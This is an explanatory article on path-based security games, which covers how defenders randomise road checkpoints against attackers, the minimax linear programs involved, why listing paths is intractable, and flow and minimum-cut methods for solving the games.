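# Security games played on paths: why the strategies cannot be listed, and how the games are solved without listing them

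## The game, and how it is solved when every strategy can be listed

A path-based security game is a mathematical model in which an attacker tries to get through a network from an entry point to somewhere valuable, and a defender tries to stop the attacker with a few checkpoints or patrols. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, so both benefit from choosing at random, but with unequal probabilities because some roads matter more than others. Solving the game means finding how often the defender should guard each set of roads and how often the attacker should take each route. Researchers have applied the model to police checkpoints, subway patrols, computer networks and military supply convoys. The terms "attacker" and "defender" don't imply who is in the right. In the convoy case, for example, the attacker is the supply vehicle.

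Much of this work goes back to the attacks on Mumbai that began on the evening of 26 November 2008, when ten gunmen came ashore in the south of the city, some at a fishing colony on the western side of the peninsula and some at a dock on the eastern side. Collins and Spencer, in *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 16 Mumbai Terrorist Attacks*, describe how the gunmen split into five pairs, set off on foot or by taxi along planned routes, and attacked six sites, including the main railway terminus and two hotels. Shortly after midnight, one pair driving west in a hijacked vehicle reached a checkpoint that police had set up hurriedly after a wounded officer radioed which way the vehicle was heading. Officers there killed one man and captured the other.

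Deciding where to put checkpoints is much harder when nobody has radioed in any information. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Mumbai police responded to the attacks by scheduling a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. A checkpoint that never moves is of little use against attackers who have scouted the city, and the scout for the Mumbai attack made five surveillance trips there in under two years. *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues) points out that even a rotating schedule leaves gaps that a patient observer can find. These weaknesses have led to interest in placing checkpoints at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

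### The rules

In *Urban Security*, Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010) introduced the version of the game that Jain and colleagues later studied. The road network is a graph, with junctions as nodes and streets as edges. Some nodes are sources, where the attacker may start, such as landing spots on the coast, and some are targets, each with its own positive value. The attacker picks one path from any source to any target, and the defender picks *k* edges and puts a checkpoint on each. If the path avoids every checkpoint, the attacker gets the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. If the path crosses any checkpoint, both get zero. The game is therefore zero-sum.

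Both players know the map, the target values and the number of checkpoints. A checkpoint always catches an attacker who passes through it, and neither player changes plans during the attack. A pure strategy is one complete choice by a player. The attacker's pure strategy is a path, and the defender's is a placement of all *k* checkpoints, called an allocation.

The defender can move too. *MLN-EIGS* (Samanta, Kimura et al., 2026) models police units that move around a road network while a criminal heads for one of several exits. A pure strategy for the defender is then a joint timetable that gives the junctions each unit occupies and when each stay starts and ends. A unit catches the attacker if both are at the same junction at the same time. To keep track of time, *MLN-EIGS* copies the road map once for every time step and links the copies according to travel times, so that a route with a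 timetable becomes an ordinary path through the copies. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling et al., 2024) lets both players move through a graph of this kind, in which every edge leads from one layer to the next. Besides simple pursuit, its model covers a bomber who must stay at the target for a while to set up the device, and a supplier whose delivery loses value with every delay.

### Whether a second interception counts

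The checkpoint game has an all-or-nothing payoff, because the first checkpoint on the attacker's path ends the attack and a second has no further effect. Under an additive payoff, every interception adds to the attacker's penalty, and the total is a sum over edges. Černý and colleagues compare a speeding driver, who can collect one fine after another, with a drunk driver, whose trip ends with the first arrest.

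This changes how the attacker should play. Černý and colleagues give an example with two forks in a row, each offering an upper and a lower road. The defender chooses one side and covers it at both forks. Suppose the defender chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker who switches sides between the forks meets the defender exactly once, while one who stays on the same side meets the defender either twice or never. If the attacker loses 1 for each meeting, both plans lose 1 on average. Under the all-or-nothing payoff, switching always fails and staying succeeds half the time, so in equilibrium the attacker never switches, and the choice at the second fork has to depend on the choice at the first.

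An additive payoff suits cases where the traveller can suffer damage and carry on. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025) add up the travel time of each road on a vehicle's route, plus a penalty for each of those roads that the opponent has disrupted. In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe reject a sum over edges for checkpoints, because the payoff there depends on whether the police intercept the attacker at all. That seems right for Mumbai, and the rest of this section uses the all-or-nothing payoff.

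### Four roads and two checkpoints

An example from the 2011 paper by Jain and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. Three parallel roads, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, lead from the source *s* to a target *t*₁, and a fourth road, *e*₄, leads from *t*₁ to a second target, *t*₂. Target *t*₁ is worth 1 and *t*₂ is worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints, so there are six allocations, one for each pair of roads. The attacker also has six pure strategies, because each of the three parallel roads can be followed by stopping at *t*₁ or continuing along *e*₄ to *t*₂. The table gives the attacker's payoff for every combination.

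| Guarded roads | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | *e*₃ | *e*₁, *e*₄ | *e*₂, *e*₄ | *e*₃, *e*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ and *e*₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *e*₁ and *e*₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *e*₂ and *e*₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *e*₁ and *e*₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *e*₂ and *e*₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *e*₃ and *e*₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any fixed allocation does badly against an attacker who knows it. If both checkpoints are on parallel roads, the attacker takes the third road and continues to *t*₂ for a payoff of 2. If one checkpoint is on *e*₄, two parallel roads are open, so the attacker can take either one to *t*₁ for a payoff of 1.

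The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Suppose, as a first attempt, that the defender draws one of the six allocations with equal probability. An attacker who takes *e*₁ to *t*₁ avoids three of the six and has an expected payoff of 1/2. An attacker who continues to *t*₂ avoids one, the allocation on *e*₂ and *e*₃, and has an expected payoff of 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Stopping at *t*₁ is therefore the attacker's best response. A best response is a pure strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's mixed strategy. The defender's mixed strategy reduces the attacker's expected payoff to 1/2, from 1 under the best fixed allocation.

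If the attacker also chooses evenly among the six paths, the expected payoff is the average of the table, 5/12. The attacker could raise it to 1/2 by always stopping at *t*₁, and the defender could lower it to 1/3 by guarding *e*₄ and any one of the other roads. Each player would gain 1/12. The sum of the two possible gains, 1/6, is the equilibrium gap. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) calls it the duality gap and uses it to measure how far a pair of strategies is from a solution. The gap is zero exactly when neither player can gain by switching, and such a pair is a Nash equilibrium.

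By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the lowest expected payoff the defender can hold the attacker to equals the highest the attacker can guarantee. This number is the value of the game. For the four roads it is between 1/3 and 1/2, because the defender's even draw holds the attacker to 1/2 and the attacker's even draw guarantees 1/3.

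### The linear program

To find the value exactly, let *i* index the allocations and *j* the paths. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability of allocation *i* and *T*ⱼ the value of the target at the end of path *j*. Let *m*ᵢⱼ be 1 if allocation *i* misses path *j*, and 0 if the two share an edge. The defender plays exactly one allocation at a time, so the probability that path *j* succeeds is the total probability of the allocations that miss it.

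The defender wants to make the attacker's best expected payoff as small as possible. That payoff is the maximum over all paths, which is not a linear function, so the standard method adds a variable *v*, requires it to be at least as large as the expected payoff of every path, and minimizes it.

minimise *v*

subject to *T*ⱼ · Σᵢ *m*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ ≤ *v* for every path *j*,

Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1, and *x*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every allocation *i*.

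Apart from *v*, the program has one variable for each allocation and one constraint for each path. (Jain and colleagues write the program from the defender's side and maximise a negative payoff, which is equivalent.) The variables are probabilities of whole allocations because the probabilities of guarding single edges can be misleading.

The program also yields the attacker's strategy. Each constraint of a linear program has a dual variable, which measures how much the optimum would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. If the attacker's payoff on path *j* fell by a small amount *d*, the defender could lower *v* by about *a*ⱼ*d*, where *a*ⱼ is the dual variable of path *j*. Reducing the payoff on every path by *d* would lower *v* by exactly *d*, so the dual variables add up to 1. They are the probabilities with which the attacker should choose the paths. If a path's payoff is below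 *v* at the optimum, its dual variable is zero and an optimal attacker never takes it.

Written out as a program of its own, the dual is the attacker's problem:

maximise *w*

subject to Σⱼ *T*ⱼ*m*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ ≥ *w* for every allocation *i*,

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ = 1, and *a*ⱼ ≥ 0 for every path *j*.

The variables and constraints are now swapped, with one variable for each path and one constraint for each allocation. Both programs have the same optimum, which is the value of the game, and solving either one gives the strategies of both players.

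The solution is the same whether the attacker observes the defender's probabilities beforehand or both players move at once. The defender's program assumes that the attacker responds with the best possible path, and in a zero-sum game the strategy that limits this worst case is also an equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, cite this as a known result for all finite two-player zero-sum games. They also give a small non-zero-sum game in which being able to commit first raises a player's payoff from 1 to 2.5. Samanta and colleagues call their pursuit of a fleeing criminal a Stackelberg game, the name for games with a first mover, but the order of moves does not matter there either, because the probabilities of escape and capture always add up to 1.

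### Solving the example

For the four roads, symmetry does most of the work. The three parallel roads are interchangeable, so the defender can give the same probability *x* to each pair of parallel roads and the same probability *y* to each pair that includes *e*₄. These add up to 1, so 3*x* + 3*y* = 1. An attacker who takes *e*₁ to *t*₁ runs into two allocations of the first sort and one of the second, and gets caught with probability 2*x* + *y*. If the attacker continues to *t*₂, the other two allocations with a checkpoint on *e*₄ also do their work, and the probability rises to 2*x* + 3*y*. At the optimum both targets are equally attractive:

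1 · (1 − 2*x* − *y*) = 2 · (1 − 2*x* − 3*y*)

The two equations give *x* = 2/9 and *y* = 1/9. With these probabilities, an attacker who takes a short path such as *e*₁ evades the allocations {*e*₂, *e*₃}, {*e*₂, *e*₄} and {*e*₃, *e*₄}, which have total probability 2/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 4/9. The target is worth 1, so the expected payoff is 4/9. An attacker who takes a long path such as *e*₁, *e*₄ evades only {*e*₂, *e*₃}, which has probability 2/9, but the target is worth 2, so the expected payoff is again 2 × 2/9 = 4/9. No path gives the attacker more.

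Suppose the attacker takes each short path with probability *p* and each long path with probability *q*, so that 3*p* + 3*q* = 1. With checkpoints on *e*₁ and *e*₂, the defender leaves open one short path and one long one and concedes *p* + 2*q*. With checkpoints on *e*₁ and *e*₄, the defender leaves open two short paths and concedes 2*p*. The two losses are equal when *p* = 2*q*, which gives *p* = 2/9 and *q* = 1/9. So the attacker aims at *t*₁ with probability 2/3 and at *t*₂ with probability 1/3, and in both cases picks each first road with equal probability. Against this mixture, each of the six allocations concedes 4/9. Neither player can gain by switching, so the equilibrium gap is zero and the value of the game is 4/9.

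Each player's support, the set of pure strategies played with positive probability, is the full list of six. The attacker goes for the less valuable target twice as often because the defender can block all access to *t*₂ with a single checkpoint. If the attacker went to *t*₂ more often, allocations that include *e*₄ would concede less than 4/9.

The solution depends on what happens to an attacker who is caught. In the game that Zhuang and colleagues study, a caught attacker loses the value of the target instead of getting nothing. On the four roads, an attacker who aims for *t*₂ then stands to lose more as well as gain more. The defender should leave *e*₄ unguarded and guard each pair of parallel roads with probability 1/3. This catches the attacker with probability 2/3 on the way to either target, so the attacker expects −1/3 at *t*₁ and −2/3 at *t*₂, and never goes on to *t*₂.

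For this network, the linear program has six allocation probabilities and six path constraints, and a computer solves it instantly. Because the number of paths grows very rapidly with the size of the network, Tsai and colleagues, who tested their methods on the Seoul subway, considered listing every strategy useful mainly as a benchmark for faster methods.

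## How fast the number of paths grows, and what that rules out

The four-road network gave each player six pure strategies. In a larger network, the defender's list grows with every extra checkpoint. On 600 streets, about as many as in the map of southern Mumbai that Jain and colleagues used, one checkpoint has 600 possible positions, four checkpoints have about 5.3 billion, and ten have 1.5 × 10²¹. A defender with one or two checkpoints could still list every allocation. The attacker's list depends only on the network, so it is long even when the defender has few checkpoints.

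In the checkpoint game, only routes that never visit a node twice, called simple paths, matter. If a route contains a loop, the attacker can cut it out and still reach the same target, and any checkpoint on the shorter route was also on the longer one. The counts below include only simple paths.

### Counting the paths

If *n* nodes are in a fixed order, with a one-way edge from each node to every later one, there are 2ⁿ⁻² paths from the first node to the last. This is because a path can include or skip each of the *n* − 2 nodes in between, and must visit the ones it includes in order. There are 262,144 paths for 20 nodes and about 3.2 × 10²⁹ for 100. Jain and colleagues tested their algorithm on graphs of this kind, with 20 to 100 nodes, because they give both players so many strategies.

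A layered graph with *w* choices at each of *L* steps has *w*ᴸ paths. A police unit on a square street grid can move in four directions or wait, so it has up to five choices per time step. That allows up to 9.8 million routes over ten steps and up to 9.5 × 10¹³ over twenty. The true numbers are lower because junctions at the edge of the map have fewer exits. The layered graph stays small. For a map with 100 junctions, twenty steps need 21 copies of each junction, or 2,100 nodes.

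Two-way streets allow detours, which greatly increase the number of paths. The table shows how many paths lead from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner. The last column comes from *Self avoiding walks*, a table in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Blocks per side | Junctions | Streets | Paths that only go east or south | All simple paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
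| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 20 | 184 |
| 4 | 25 | 40 | 70 | 8,512 |
| 5 | 36 | 60 | 252 | 1,262,816 |
| 6 | 49 | 84 | 924 | 575,780,564 |
| 8 | 81 | 144 | 12,870 | 3.27 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 121 | 220 | 184,756 | 1.57 × 10²⁴ |

An attacker who only goes east or south on a grid with *n* blocks per side takes 2*n* steps with at most two choices at each, so there are fewer than 4ⁿ such paths. If detours are allowed, Guttmann and Jensen (2022), in *Self-avoiding walks and polygons crossing a domain*, estimate that the count grows roughly as 1.74455 to the power *n*², the number of blocks on the whole map. Doubling the side of the map therefore quadruples the exponent. Their fuller formula, which adds two fitted constants to the exponent, gives 1.58 × 10²⁴ paths for *n* = 10, within one percent of the true count. A computer that found a trillion paths a second would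 need about 50,000 years to list them all.

The extreme case is the complete graph, in which a two-way edge joins every pair of nodes. With 20 nodes and fixed endpoints, a path may visit any of the other 18 nodes in any order. There are 18!/(18 − *j*)! ways to visit exactly *j* of them, and adding these up for *j* from 0 to 18 gives

18! × (1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/18!).

The sum in brackets is the start of the series for *e* ≈ 2.718. The terms it leaves out, multiplied by 18!, add up to less than 1/18, so the number of paths is exactly the integer part of *e* × 18!, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁶.

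Jain and colleagues give a larger figure for this graph, 6.6 × 10¹⁸. This matches the total number of paths over all 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of endpoints, since 380 × 1.74 × 10¹⁶ is about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. An attacker with one source and one target has only 1.74 × 10¹⁶ paths. The graph has 190 edges, so a defender with five checkpoints has 1,956,800,538 possible allocations, which the same paper gives as "2 billion".

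### A program too large to write down

For the complete graph with 20 nodes, the defender's linear program would have about 2 billion variables and 1.74 × 10¹⁶ constraints. The table showing which allocations miss which paths would have 3.4 × 10²⁵ entries.

Real road maps also have too many paths to list. For a Mumbai map with 252 junctions, Jain and colleagues report at least 10¹² attacker paths and about 10¹⁰ allocations of four checkpoints. The payoff table, which pairs every allocation with every path, would have at least 10²² entries and would fill more than a billion terabytes even at one bit per entry.

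Shortening only the defender's list isn't enough. Suppose an analyst guesses a mixed strategy that uses a few hundred allocations. How well it protects the targets depends on the attacker's best path, so the analyst has to check the constraint for every path. At a million paths a second, this would take about 550 years on the complete graph. Checking only a sample isn't safe, because a single overlooked path that avoids all the checkpoints gives the attacker the target's full value.

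The analyst also cannot discard some paths in advance as clearly worse than others. Any two different simple paths between the same endpoints each have at least one edge that the other lacks. A checkpoint on such an edge stops only the path that contains it, so each path does better than the other against some checkpoint.

### Counting can be hard too

Even counting the paths in an arbitrary network is difficult. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the counting problems in which a computer can check any proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. Counting simple paths belongs to this class because a computer can quickly check that a route follows existing streets, joins the right endpoints and never repeats a junction. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem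 in the class.

Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems*, showed that counting the simple paths between two nodes is #P-complete, as are many other natural counting problems. Such problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, which ask only whether a solution exists, because the number of solutions also shows whether there are any. *Effectively Counting s-t Simple Paths in Directed Graphs* (2021) states that the result holds for both one-way and two-way streets, and cites an algorithm by Bax whose running time is 2ⁿ times a polynomial for *n* nodes. For 20 nodes, 2ⁿ is only about a million, so counting the paths can be much quicker than listing them, but for 252 nodes it is about 7 × 10⁷⁵.

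Layered graphs avoid this difficulty because they have no cycles. Valiant's proof uses graphs with cycles, as *Counting approximately-shortest paths in directed acyclic graphs* (2013) points out. Without cycles, a computer can go through the nodes in order and find the number of paths to each one by adding up the numbers for the nodes that lead directly to it. The same paper proves that counting is #P-complete even without cycles if edges have lengths and only paths up to a given total length are included.

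### Compressed lists

Many paths share long stretches, so a list that writes out each path in full repeats a lot. A zero-suppressed decision diagram stores the shared parts once. In *Power of Enumeration* (2017), Minato, who invented these diagrams, gives an example with five streets. Street *e*₁ leads from the source to junction *a*, and *e*₂ leads from the source to junction *b*. Street *e*₃ joins *a* and *b*, while *e*₄ leads from *a* to the target and *e*₅ from *b* to the target. The four simple paths from source to target are *e*₁*e*₄, *e*₂*e*₅, *e*₁*e*₃*e*₅ and *e*₂*e*₃*e*₄.

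The diagram takes the streets in order, and each branching point separates the paths that use the next street from those that don't. After *e*₁ and *e*₃, the attacker is at *b* and has only *e*₅ left to take. The same is true after *e*₂ without *e*₃, so both branches lead to the same point in the diagram. The diagram also omits every point where using the street could never complete a path, which leaves six branching points in total.

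A diagram with six branching points for four paths is not much more compact than a list, but the advantage grows quickly with the number of paths. A grid with 14 blocks per side has 2.27 × 10⁴⁷ corner-to-corner paths, and Minato reports a diagram that represents all of them with 144,759,636 branching points. Donald Knuth's algorithm Simpath builds it in a few minutes.

Simpath works across the map one street at a time, without first listing the paths. It keeps track of the frontier, the junctions that touch both streets already decided and streets still to come. The streets chosen so far form a few fragments of a path. How these fragments can be completed depends only on which frontier junctions are loose ends and which loose ends belong to the same fragment. Simpath merges any two partial selections that match on both.

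The time and memory the method needs depend on the number of distinct frontier states. Iwashita, Nakazawa and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Computation of the Number of Paths in a Grid Graph*, dropped the diagram and kept only a running count for each state. Even so, memory use roughly tripled with each extra block per side. Their program for general graphs used 145 megabytes at 14 blocks per side and 297 gigabytes at 21, and at 23 it needed more than the 1.5 terabytes available. A version specialized for grids reached 25 in nine runs of 18 hours each.

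Outside grids, the relevant measure is pathwidth, which describes how far a graph is from being a single line. It is 1 for a line and *n* − 1 for a complete graph with *n* nodes. Inoue, Yasuda and colleagues (2023), in *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023*, compared a solver based on decision diagrams with one that visits paths one at a time, on 1,360 test problems with a limit on path length. Both solved 392 problems, only the diagram solver solved another 283, only the one-at-a-time solver solved another 112, and neither solved the remaining 573. A high pathwidth slowed the diagram solver, while a high length limit slowed the other solver because it allowed more paths. In the competition, contestants counted as many as 10⁴¹ paths, but no entry solved 11 of the 150 problems within the ten-minute limit.

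City maps have fairly low pathwidth. The grid with 14 blocks per side has 225 junctions, almost as many as the Mumbai map, so a diagram could probably hold all of the attacker's paths on that map. This still wouldn't solve the game, because the diagram merges partial paths that have the same possible continuations, and under the all-or-nothing payoff a continuation's value can depend on which partial path came before it. Suppose the defender mixes two allocations, A and B, and two partial paths meet at a junction. The first has already crossed a checkpoint in A, and the second has crossed one in B. The next street has a checkpoint in A only. This checkpoint changes nothing for an attacker on the first path, whom A has already stopped, but it removes the last chance of success for an attacker on the second.

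The diagram would have to keep these two cases apart for a computer to find the best path. With *m* allocations, there are up to 2ᵐ sets of allocations that have already caught the attacker, and each may need its own branch. These extra branches aren't needed when the quantity being minimized is a sum over the individual choices. Minato describes a power network with 468 switches, whose 10⁶⁰ valid settings fit in a diagram of less than 100 megabytes. Once the diagram is built, a computer can efficiently find the setting with the lowest total.

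### Searching without listing

When costs are additive, the diagram is often unnecessary too. If each edge in the ordered graph with 100 nodes and 3.2 × 10²⁹ paths has a length, a computer can find the shortest path by going through the nodes in order and recording the shortest distance to each. It looks at each of the 4,950 edges once. At every node it can discard all the routes there except the shortest, because the length of the rest of the trip doesn't depend on how the traveler got there. Dijkstra's algorithm uses the same idea on graphs with cycles, if no length is negative.

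This applies directly to a defender with one checkpoint. The checkpoint can be on only one street at a time, so the probability that it catches the attacker is the sum, over the streets on the attacker's path, of the probability that it is on that street. If each street's length is set to its probability, the shortest path to a target is the safest for the attacker. On the complete graph with 20 nodes and one target, a single shortest-path search over 190 edges therefore checks all 1.74 × 10¹⁶ constraints. With more checkpoints, one allocation may cover two streets on the same path, and the sum then counts that allocation twice.

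So neither the number of paths nor the difficulty of counting them is a good guide to how hard a game is to solve. Finding a shortest path, for example, is easy even on networks whose paths are hard to count. In experiments by Černý and colleagues, the structure of the graph and the values of the targets often affected solution times more than the size of the graph did.

### Good strategies can be short

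An optimal mixed strategy could in principle spread its probability over an enormous number of allocations, but a defender who accepts a small loss can use far fewer. Lipton and Young proved this for zero-sum games in general (*Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*), and Althöfer proved it independently (*On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations*, 1994).

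Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has *N* pure strategies. For any error ε > 0, take a whole number *k* larger than ln *N* / (2ε²). Then the player can guarantee an expected payoff within ε of the value of the game by picking with equal probability from some list of *k* pure strategies, possibly with repeats.

The proof is short. For the checkpoint game, let *V* be the value and let the defender draw *k* allocations independently from an optimal mixed strategy. Now fix one attacker path. Against each draw, this path earns the attacker something between 0 and 1, and the expected amount is at most *V* because the defender's strategy is optimal. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation, gives

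Pr(the path's average payoff against the *k* draws is at least *V* + ε) ≤ e^(−2*k*ε²).

The probability that at least one of the *N* paths earns *V* + ε or more is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most *N* e^(−2*k*ε²). This bound is less than 1 when *k* is larger than ln *N* / (2ε²). The draw then has a positive probability of producing a list against which every path earns less than *V* + ε, so at least one such list exists.

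The complete graph with 20 nodes has *N* = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ paths, so ln *N* is about 37.4. If the target is worth 1 and the defender accepts an error of 0.1, the defender needs *k* = 37.4/0.02, or about 1,900 of the 2 billion possible allocations. Each allocation is a list of five street numbers, so the strategy fits in ten kilobytes. The attacker needs only about 1,100 paths because the defender has fewer possible strategies.

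Because *k* depends on the logarithm of *N*, doubling the number of paths adds only 35 allocations at an error of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01, however, makes the list 100 times longer, or about 187,000 allocations. If the most valuable target is worth *M* instead of 1, the error grows to ε*M*. These are worst-case figures, and the equilibria that Černý and colleagues computed used only a tiny fraction of the available paths.

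The proof shows that a short list exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the draws come from an optimal strategy, which is not yet known. The algnotes page *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* describes an algorithm that builds a list directly, one strategy per round. For the defender, each round would total what each attacker path would have earned against the allocations chosen so far, give paths with high totals exponentially more weight, and add the allocation that does best against the weighted mixture. The number of rounds is modest unless the value of the game is very small, but each round uses a weight for every path, which on the complete graph means 1.74 × 10¹⁶ weights.

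Checking someone else's list is also difficult. Given the 1,900 allocations, the analyst would have to find the path that the most allocations miss. Each allocation covers five streets and may meet the same path several times, so adding up the probabilities street by street can give the wrong answer.

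## Replacing paths by edge probabilities: when it is exact and when it fails

When the defender has only one checkpoint, the chance of an interception is the sum of the probabilities that each street on the attacker's path is guarded. This suggests replacing paths and allocations with the probability that the attacker uses each edge and the probability that the defender guards it. The replacement is exact in some games, but in the checkpoint game with targets of different value, it can lead to a plan far worse than the best one.

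### From paths to flows

When a player moves through a layered graph according to a mixed strategy, the probability that the player uses an edge is the total probability of the paths that contain it. The probabilities on the edges out of the source add up to 1. At every node between the source and the last layer, the probabilities on the incoming edges have the same total as those on the outgoing edges, because a player who enters a node also leaves it. A set of non-negative numbers on the edges that satisfies these conservation conditions is a flow.

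Conversely, every flow comes from some mixed strategy, which the player can carry out without a list of paths. At each node, the player draws the next edge at random, with probability equal to the edge's flow divided by the total flow through the node. The player starts at the source with probability 1, so the player takes each edge out of it with probability equal to that edge's flow. The player therefore reaches each node in the next layer with probability equal to the flow into it, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

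Suppose a path passes two forks in a row, each with an upper and a lower road, and the flow on the upper road is 0.7 at the first fork and 0.4 at the second. Choosing the road at each fork independently gives the route upper-upper a probability of 0.28, upper-lower 0.42, lower-upper 0.12 and lower-lower 0.18.

Another way to split a flow into paths is to pick any path whose edges all carry flow, give it a probability equal to the smallest flow on any of its edges, subtract that amount from each of them, and repeat until no flow is left. Every round empties at least one edge, so there are never more paths than edges. On the two forks, this can give upper-lower 0.6, lower-upper 0.3 and upper-upper 0.1. The mixed strategy is different, but the player uses each road as often as before.

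On a graph with cycles, the conservation rule also allows flow that goes around a cycle without coming from the source. Layered graphs have no cycles, so they don't have this problem.

### Payoffs that add up

Under an additive payoff, all mixed strategies with the same flow are equally good. Let *f*(*e*) be the attacker's flow on edge *e* and *h*(*e*′) the defender's flow on edge *e*′, and let *Q*(*e*′, *e*) be what the attacker receives when the two players use these edges, for example −1 if they meet there and 0 otherwise. The players choose independently, so they use this pair of edges with probability *h*(*e*′)*f*(*e*). The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another, and the attacker's expected payoff is therefore

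Σ *Q*(*e*′, *e*) *h*(*e*′) *f*(*e*), summed over all pairs of edges.

In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý and colleagues use this to solve the game with a linear program of modest size. Once the defender's flow is fixed, each attacker edge has a fixed expected payoff, and the attacker only has to find the path with the highest total. Let *g*(*u*) be an upper bound on what the attacker can still earn from node *u* onwards. The defender's program is then:

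minimise *g*(source)

subject to *g*(*u*) ≥ *g*(*u*′) + Σ *Q*(*e*′, *e*) *h*(*e*′) for every attacker edge *e* from *u* to *u*′, summing over the defender's edges *e*′,

*g*(*t*) = 0 for every target *t*, and *h* is a flow.

(The published constraint has the two ends of the edge swapped.) The dual variables of the edge constraints give the attacker's flow.

Suppose there are two forks, and the defender covers the upper side of both with probability *p* and the lower side of both otherwise. At each fork, the attacker loses *p* on average by going up and 1 − *p* by going down, so the attacker's best average result over both forks is −2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The defender minimizes this by choosing *p* = 1/2, which makes the value of the game −1.

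The linear program stays small on real maps. With 100 junctions, 20 time steps and up to five choices per step, the layered graph has at most 10,000 edges per player. The program then has about 12,000 variables and a similar number of constraints, a size that commercial software solves routinely.

### Guards with different prices

An additive payoff does not make a game easy if the defender's choices are hard to describe. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý and colleagues give each road its own disruption cost and the opponent a fixed budget. They consider a network with only one path, where the vehicle has no decision to make and the opponent must pick the roads that cause the greatest total penalty within the budget. This is the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so finding an equilibrium of the game is NP-hard too.

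Suppose the budget is 10. Disrupting road A costs 6 and adds a penalty of 7, while roads B and C each cost 5 and add 5. The best affordable plan is to disrupt B and C for a total penalty of 10, so no mixture of affordable plans can average more than 10. A program with only edge probabilities would give a solution that disrupts A always and B with probability 0.8, which costs 10 on average and appears to give a penalty of 11. But A and B together cost 11, so the opponent can never disrupt both.

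*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the general rule that the achievable probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of the defender's pure strategies. When every checkpoint costs the same, these are all the probabilities between 0 and 1 whose total is at most *k*. When costs differ, every pure strategy in the average must fit the budget, and keeping the average cost within the budget doesn't guarantee this.

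Knapsack problems are among the easier NP-hard problems. If all the costs are whole numbers and the budget is not too large, dynamic programming over the budget solves them exactly. The problem also becomes easy if the opponent can disrupt part of a road for a proportional share of its cost.

### Equal targets and the minimum cut

The all-or-nothing checkpoint game also has an easy case, with one source and one target. Suppose the defender has *k* checkpoints. A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from source to target, and a minimum cut is the smallest such set, with size *c*. If *k* is at least *c*, the defender blocks the whole minimum cut and always catches the attacker. Otherwise, the probability of capture in equilibrium is *k*/*c*.

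The defender can guarantee this much by guarding *k* of the *c* cut edges, chosen uniformly at random. Every path crosses the cut, and the defender guards each cut edge with probability *k*/*c*.

The attacker can limit the probability of capture to the same value. By Menger's theorem, a network whose minimum cut has *c* edges has *c* paths from source to target that share no edge. The attacker picks one of them uniformly at random. Each checkpoint blocks at most one of these paths, so *k* checkpoints catch the attacker with probability at most *k*/*c*.

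This solves some games that have too many strategies to list. In the complete graph with 20 nodes, the minimum cut consists of the 19 edges at the source. The attacker needs only 19 of the 1.74 × 10¹⁶ paths, namely the direct edge and the 18 paths through one other node. Five checkpoints catch the attacker with probability 5/19, or about 26 percent. On a square grid of any size with the source and target at opposite corners, only two edges leave the source, so one checkpoint catches the attacker half the time.

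The method goes back to *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995), which models the interception of drugs on rivers, roads and air routes in Latin America and the Caribbean. In the basic game, one inspector watches one edge and detects a passing smuggler with a known probability that depends on the edge. The paper shows that network-flow methods find optimal strategies in polynomial time, and also covers several inspectors and unknown origins and destinations.

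Imperfect detection changes the calculation only slightly. Each edge with detection probability *q* gets a capacity of 1/*q*, and the inspector finds the cut with the smallest total capacity, *C*. The inspector chooses each edge in that cut with probability (1/*q*)/*C*. Edges where detection is less likely are therefore inspected more often, and the chance of detection on each cut edge is 1/*C*. On three parallel roads with detection probabilities 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the capacities are 1, 2 and 2. The inspector watches the roads with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and detects the smuggler with probability 1/5 whichever road the smuggler takes.

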